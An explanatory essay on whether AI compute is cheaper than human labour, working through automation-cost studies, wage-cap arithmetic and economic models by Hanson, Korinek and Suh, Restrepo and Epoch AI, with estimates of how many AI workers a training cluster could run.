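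In April 2026 Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said of his team that "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". The remark appeared in Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now*, which also mentioned that Uber's technology chief had already used up the company's AI budget for the year. Catanzaro's team works on deep learning, so its computing bill may include training models and running experiments as well as using agents. Axios doesn't break the bill down, and a research team could spend more on computing than on pay without using any agents.

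AI spending per employee doesn't show whether AI is cheaper than people, because it leaves out how much work gets done. Suppose an engineer who costs $1,200 a day uses another $1,200 of AI. If the engineer's output triples, the AI has added two days' work at $600 a day, half what the engineer costs. If output rises by only half, the added work costs $2,400 a day. Spending can also rise as AI gets cheaper. If the cost of a task halves and staff give AI four times as many tasks, spending doubles.

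In an OpenAI survey of its researchers, the median of 101 respondents said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI. If six people with agents are worth ten without, each person's agents replace two-thirds of a colleague. At October's median of $2,400 a day, the agents are worth their list price only if a colleague costs at least $3,600 a day, or about $900,000 a year. Some researchers at leading labs may well cost that much, but few engineers elsewhere do. The question was hypothetical, though, and respondents may misjudge how much the agents help them.

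### When a system is worth building

Firms that pay by the token can start small and stop at any time. A firm that needs its own system must pay most of the cost before the system does any work, so the cost per task depends on how many tasks the firm has. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere analyzed this effect in two studies of computer vision, software that interprets images.

In the 2024 study, Svanberg and colleagues looked at tasks that computer vision could in principle do, known as exposed tasks. For each task, they estimated how accurate a system would have to be to replace a worker, and how much a system that accurate would cost to build and run. They counted automation as worthwhile if this cost was less than the wages the firm would save, which depend on how many workers do the task and how much of their time it takes. They repeated the comparison for firms of different sizes because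 a large firm can spread the cost of one system over more workers.

Suppose a system that inspects products costs $200,000 to build and lasts five years, which works out to $40,000 a year. It also costs $500 a year for each worker whose inspections it takes over. Workers earn $50,000 a year and spend a tenth of their time inspecting, so automation saves $5,000 of pay per worker. A firm with five such workers would save $25,000 a year in pay but spend $42,500 on the system, so it keeps doing inspections by hand. The system saves more than it costs once a firm has at least nine such workers. A firm with 100 would save $500,000 a year in pay and spend $90,000.

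Svanberg and colleagues found that automation was worthwhile for 23% of the pay that went to exposed tasks. This is a share of the pay for visual tasks only, though people often misread it as 23% of jobs. Most workers who do a visual task also do many other things, and the figure excludes their pay for those, along with all the pay of workers who do no visual tasks. In the inspection example, a firm with 100 workers saves the equivalent of ten people's time, but all 100 still have nine-tenths of their work to do.

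In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (March 2026), Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues identified 420 exposed tasks in 263 occupations, about 2% of the 18,796 tasks in the US Department of Labor's database of what workers do. The accuracy each task needs came from a survey of 3,778 workers and other experts.

The main change was to let a firm automate part of a task. In a simplified form, the cost of a task with AI is:

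cost = pay × (1 − v × r) + cost of the AI system

Here v is the share of the work that is visual, and r is the share of the visual work that the system takes over. A more accurate system has a higher r, but each gain in accuracy costs more than the last. The firm therefore stops improving the system when the next gain would cost more than it would save in wages.

Suppose a firm pays workers $1 million a year for a task, and half the work is visual. A system that does 80% of the visual work costs $100,000 a year, and one that does all of it costs $300,000. Including the remaining wages, the task would cost $700,000 a year with the first system and $800,000 with the second. Automating all the visual work would save money compared with using only people, but automating 80% of it would save more.

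To estimate r, Li and colleagues assumed that the time a person needs for a decision is proportional to how uncertain the answer is, extending a finding from psychology that reaction times rise with uncertainty. Under this assumption, a system that narrows an X-ray from 16 equally likely diagnoses to four saves half of the radiologist's time on that decision, because it halves the uncertainty from four yes-or-no questions to two. The assumption is reasonable for sorting images, but a radiologist who doesn't trust the system might check all 16 diagnoses anyway.

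When each firm builds its own system, about 11% of exposed tasks, measured by pay, are worth automating, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. The share rises sharply when one system serves every firm that does the same task. In the inspection example, a provider serving 100 firms with five workers each could charge each firm $400 a year towards building the system. With another $2,500 to run it, each firm would pay $2,900 a year to save $25,000. Firms that adopt a shared system also tend to automate most of the task, because many customers can split the cost of a more accurate system.

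The same reasoning applies to language models sold by the token, because the developer spreads the cost of training over all its customers. But each firm still has to fit the model into its own work. Li and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that firms gain from new technologies only after costly organisational changes.

The fall from 23% to 11% doesn't mean that automation became less worthwhile between 2024 and 2026, because both figures come from models, not counts of what firms automated, and the later model used a new survey and a new way of turning accuracy into saved labour. Allowing partial automation can also lower the figure by itself. In the $1 million example, a firm that had to automate all or none of the $500,000 of visual work would automate all of it, but a firm that can choose the cheaper system automates only $400,000 and saves more.

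## What economic models say about machine costs and wages

When AI can do a job for less than the wage, employers have a reason to pay people less as well as a reason to buy AI. Suppose k units of compute can replace an hour of someone's work, and each unit costs r. An employer who can rent that compute won't pay a person more than the compute costs:

wage ≤ r × k

If an hour of a bookkeeper's work takes four chip-hours, counting failed attempts, and a chip rents for $2.74 an hour, the cap on the bookkeeper's wage is $10.96 an hour. A bookkeeper who earns $30 an hour would have to accept less than $11 or find work that takes more compute to replace. Paying someone to check the machine's work would raise the cap. The cap holds only if employers can rent as much compute as they want at $2.74 per chip-hour, which they may not be able to do.

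### Why the cap may stay high

The rent r is a market price. Suppose four chips can do the work of one bookkeeper, who earns $30 an hour, but there are only enough chips to replace 1,000 of a country's 100,000 bookkeepers. Employers would pay up to $7.50 an hour for each chip, so they bid the rent up to about that level, and bookkeepers still earn about $30. The chips' owners keep the difference between the rent and the $2.60 to $2.90 an hour it costs to own and run a chip. If drug companies would pay $20 an hour for the same chips, the cap on a bookkeeper's wage would be $80 an hour, the rent for four chips, and nobody would automate bookkeeping.

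Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how such a shortage ends. They suppose that a large group of tasks suddenly becomes possible to automate, but nobody has yet built the chips to do it. At first, compute earns as much as the labour it replaces. As firms add chips, both wages and the rents on compute fall. Once machines have taken over the whole group, people work only on the remaining tasks and their wages rise again. Rents keep falling until compute earns no more than any other investment. They warn that this adjustment may take a long time.

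### Hanson's copied workers

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) considered what happens when anyone with enough money can make more workers. He assumed that computers as powerful as the brain would arrive before anyone could program human-level AI. Researchers would instead scan a person's brain and run a model of it, called an upload or emulation, which would behave like that person. He also assumed that human skills would still be valuable, that copying would be cheap and legal, and that investors would lend copies the money for their hardware.

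Suppose an uploaded contract lawyer will agree to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to repay its loan and still have a life worth living. The lawyer would keep making copies as long as contract law paid more than that. Even a few such lawyers, if they didn't collude, would push the pay of all contract lawyers down to about the lowest wage any of them would accept. The uploads willing to work for the least would also make the most copies, so Hanson expected the lowest acceptable wage to keep falling.

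Hanson later gave Gizmodo a formula for the result:

wage = hardware rent and running costs + training cost ÷ number of trained copies + premium

The premium is the amount needed to get at least two productive emulations to compete for the job. Suppose the hardware costs $2 an hour and training a specialist costs $10 million. If 100,000 copies share that training cost and each works 10,000 hours, training adds one cent an hour, so the wage is little more than the cost of the hardware.

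A second paper doesn't depend on brain scanning. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, added machine workers to a standard growth model:

output = A × (H + U)^α × K^β × M^γ

A is the level of technology, H is human labour, U is machine labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents set how much each input matters. While machine workers are too expensive to use, U is zero, and cheaper computers raise wages because they make people more productive. Once firms start buying machine workers, a person earns only what a machine worker costs, and wages fall as fast as computer prices. In Hanson's example, computer prices halve every two years, which would cut a $50 wage to $1.56 in ten years. Hanson concluded that wages might well fall below what a human needs to survive.

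Meanwhile, economic growth in the example rises from 4.3% to 45% a year. People who own a steady share of the capital therefore get much richer, even if their labour is worth almost nothing, but people who have only their labour to sell would lose. In 1994, Hanson advised readers to put their savings into a mix of assets and look for ways to sell part of their future wages.

In the model, however, wages rise with the economy if owners of capital keep spending a fixed share of their income on services that only humans can provide. When this spending equals 5% of output, the economy still doubles every 27 months, compared with 18 months if machines do everything.

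Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a society in which emulations work most of the time for near-subsistence wages, while humans live comfortably on its margins. Hanson predicts emulations' behaviour from people's behaviour, but expects firms to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Another economist, Bryan Caplan, criticised the book on Econlib (2016), asking why firms wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics content to serve their employers. If they did, most of Hanson's details about emulations' lives would be wrong.

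Hanson's 1994 essay contains a partial answer to Caplan's objection. Hanson expected investors to choose capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", and thought that ordinary people varied enough to supply them. The objection also barely weakens the wage argument, since selfless workers would accept even lower pay. In another Econlib post, Caplan agreed with Hanson that wages would fall to subsistence for both humans and robots, while humans would consume far more than they needed to survive.

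The assumption about cost is more doubtful. Hanson (2000) restated it in an online exchange, saying that running an upload would become cheaper than hiring a person before strong AI arrived. Robert Bradbury questioned when the hardware would be cheap enough. At 2026 rental prices, hardware that could simulate the firing of a brain's neurons would cost about $2,700 an hour on Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate. Trained AI agents, by contrast, already do some work for far less than people charge. The argument about copying applies to these agents too, because a developer can copy one without its consent and pay only to run it. But agents can't yet replace a whole worker the way Hanson's uploads could.

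### Three models of automation

In Hanson's simplest model, machines take over every job at once. Three newer models assume that machines take over tasks one at a time, but differ in what determines how fast this happens.

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them. The most demanding task that machines can do gets harder at a fixed exponential rate, whatever happens in the economy. Every task is needed for production, so labour earns more than capital while it is scarce. It stays scarce as long as:

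K ÷ L > Φ ÷ (1 − Φ)

Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is capital and L is labour, measured so that one unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the condition holds until machines can do 91% of tasks. After that, there is too little human-only work for everyone, so some people compete directly with machines and everyone earns the same as a unit of capital. Automation raises wages at first, but they start to fall before that point. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with this much capital, wages peak at about 83% automation and then fall by about 85%.

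Building more capital postpones the fall, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks are, machines eventually do them all and wages collapse, however much people save. If some tasks always remain out of reach, the outcome depends on speed. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages keep growing as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18% a year. They simulated four cases:

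| Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|
| The share of tasks left to people shrinks 1% a year | Grow about 2% a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Full automation in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A rapid burst, then a long tail of hard tasks | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The first result no longer holds when Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income. Wages then peak after about ten years, even at the slowest pace of automation. Letting machines do research raises wages again, because technology then progresses faster.

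How far wages fall is also disputed. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, a collapse cuts the initial wage by nearly two-thirds. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* calls their calculation misguided. If people and machines are perfect substitutes, the wage equals what a person can produce alone, and theory doesn't determine whether that is a lot or a little.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, ties wages directly to compute. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all work, given enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. In the long run:

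wage = A × CEU

CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the compute needed to replicate a person's most computationally demanding work, and A is the price of compute. This is the wage cap, r × k, except that here people earn exactly the cap. Those whose work is not worth automating earn less than the cap.

Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOPS for the brain. If replacing a person took that much computing power, the formula would give a wage of $27 to $2,700 an hour at today's H100 rental prices.

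The timing of automation depends on whether algorithms or chips are the bottleneck. If chips are scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If chips are plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how, and the people who did it can suddenly lose much of their income. In both cases labour's share of income eventually falls towards zero, because compute grows faster than the population.

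Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AI, because otherwise workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's result because the two models have different starting points. Restrepo's economy begins with no compute, while Korinek and Suh's begins with plenty of capital, which already makes workers more productive. Wages in their model collapse to what people would earn without that capital. Their starting point is closer to the present, so Restrepo's proof offers little assurance that wages that now depend on working with machines won't fall.

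In Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), investment sets the date. A planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research and other capital. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, depends on C, the compute used for training, adjusted for better algorithms and for letting the AI think longer:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) ÷ (log T − log C₀)

Here f₀ is the share already automated, C₀ is the compute at which further automation begins, and T is the compute at which AI can do everything. If f₀ is 10% and T is 10,000 times C₀, each tenfold increase in compute automates another 22.5% of tasks. The compute left over after training runs "digital workers":

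digital workers on a task = compute assigned to the task ÷ compute needed per worker

In Epoch AI's early runs of its model, investment in compute exceeded 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time, and economic growth reached 2 to 20 times its usual 3% a year. These figures are not forecasts. According to *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, with the default settings the model's planner immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic, and the world economy grows 23% in 2027. In the model, AI can also do physical work without robots.

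Wages aren't among GATE's listed outputs. But in the model, digital workers replace people one for one on automated tasks, so a person's labour on such a task can't be worth more than a digital worker's. By default, people can move freely to the remaining tasks, which would help keep their labour valuable.

| Model | What sets the date of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | Steady growth in the complexity of tasks that machines can do | Fall to the return on capital once Φ ÷ (1 − Φ) reaches K ÷ L |
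| Restrepo | Algorithms or the supply of compute, whichever is slower | Settle at A × CEU or below |
| *GATE* | Investment in chips and research | Not reported |

### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

One common argument is that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, compute is limited, so firms should use it where its lead is greatest and leave the rest to people.

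Suppose a chip can write 20 reports or answer 10 calls in an hour, while a person can write one report or answer two calls. The chip is faster at both, but each call it answers means two fewer reports, while each call the person answers means only half a report less, so it makes sense for the person to answer calls. However, the chip could answer those two calls in 12 minutes, so if it rents for $2.74 an hour, no employer would pay the person more than 55 cents an hour. The person could earn $50 an hour only if the chip rented for at least $250 an hour.

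Comparative advantage therefore guarantees people a job at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on. Restrepo adds that people won't be the only ones doing essential work. If chips wrote only reports, the economy would get ever more reports but the same number of calls, so firms would move some chips to calls. Similarly, when one trading country is much larger than the other, the large country makes both goods and its costs set their prices.

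Very low wages would matter less if food and housing prices fell as far. But people would have to compete with AI firms for land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof about total wages fails if such resources are scarce, although he expects AI to help expand their supply.

People could also keep some jobs for themselves, such as priest and judge, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs". With enough of these jobs, wages keep growing even after machines could do everything. In one simulation, a government holds back automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. Wages do grow that fast, but the economy eventually loses almost all the output it could have had.

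### How many workers a training cluster could run

How soon any of this happens depends partly on how many AI workers the available chips can run. A developer that has just trained a model already owns a large number of chips, and a standard approximation shows what they could do. Training a dense model, which uses all N of its parameters for every token, on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. Producing one token takes about 2N. In the time that training took, the same chips could therefore produce:

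6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens

The size of the model cancels out. If D is 30 trillion, the chips could produce 90 trillion tokens. Over a period as long as a 100-day training run, that is about 10.4 million tokens a second, enough for about a million AI workers at 10 tokens a second each. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as 4.4 million people on a 40-hour week.

This count is optimistic because it assumes that chips work as efficiently when producing text as in training. When producing text, they often have to wait for data from memory. If they get only a quarter as much done, the count falls to about 260,000. Long contexts reduce it further, because the model must read the whole record for each new token, and each worker's record takes up memory. Workers may also need more than 10 tokens a second. At the 50 tokens a second assumed earlier for an AI agent, the original million falls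 to about 208,000.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, can raise or lower the number of workers. If it takes as much compute as the rest of training and the developer still wants to finish in 100 days, the cluster must be twice as large and can run twice as many workers. But it also teaches models to reason at length. If a task then takes ten times as many tokens, the larger cluster does only a fifth as much work as the original would have done without the longer reasoning.

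Published estimates vary even more widely. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, drawing on work by Ajeya Cotra, estimated that the compute used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. The cluster above could run only about 285,000. Karnofsky's estimate implies a training run roughly a thousand times larger, relative to the compute needed to run one copy.

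AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million AI copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. At 500 words a second each, they would produce about 64 times as many tokens as the cluster above. The forecast depends on large efficiency gains and on chips designed for running models.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that the world's computing power could support only 6.8 million digital employees, which could produce as much code and as many documents as 68 million to 680 million people. On ordinary desktop software, though, they would be no faster than people, because agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. The value of k therefore depends heavily on the job, so a count of digital employees can't be converted into a single cap on wages.

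More capacity should lower r only if demand grows more slowly than capacity. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Demand has also grown quickly. Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 was almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Growing demand may be why rents for the newest chips have risen over the past two years despite the extra capacity.

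Higher rents don't necessarily protect wages, because k can fall at the same time. If rents double over two years while better chips and software cut the chip-hours needed for a job by three-quarters, the cap on the wage still falls by half.
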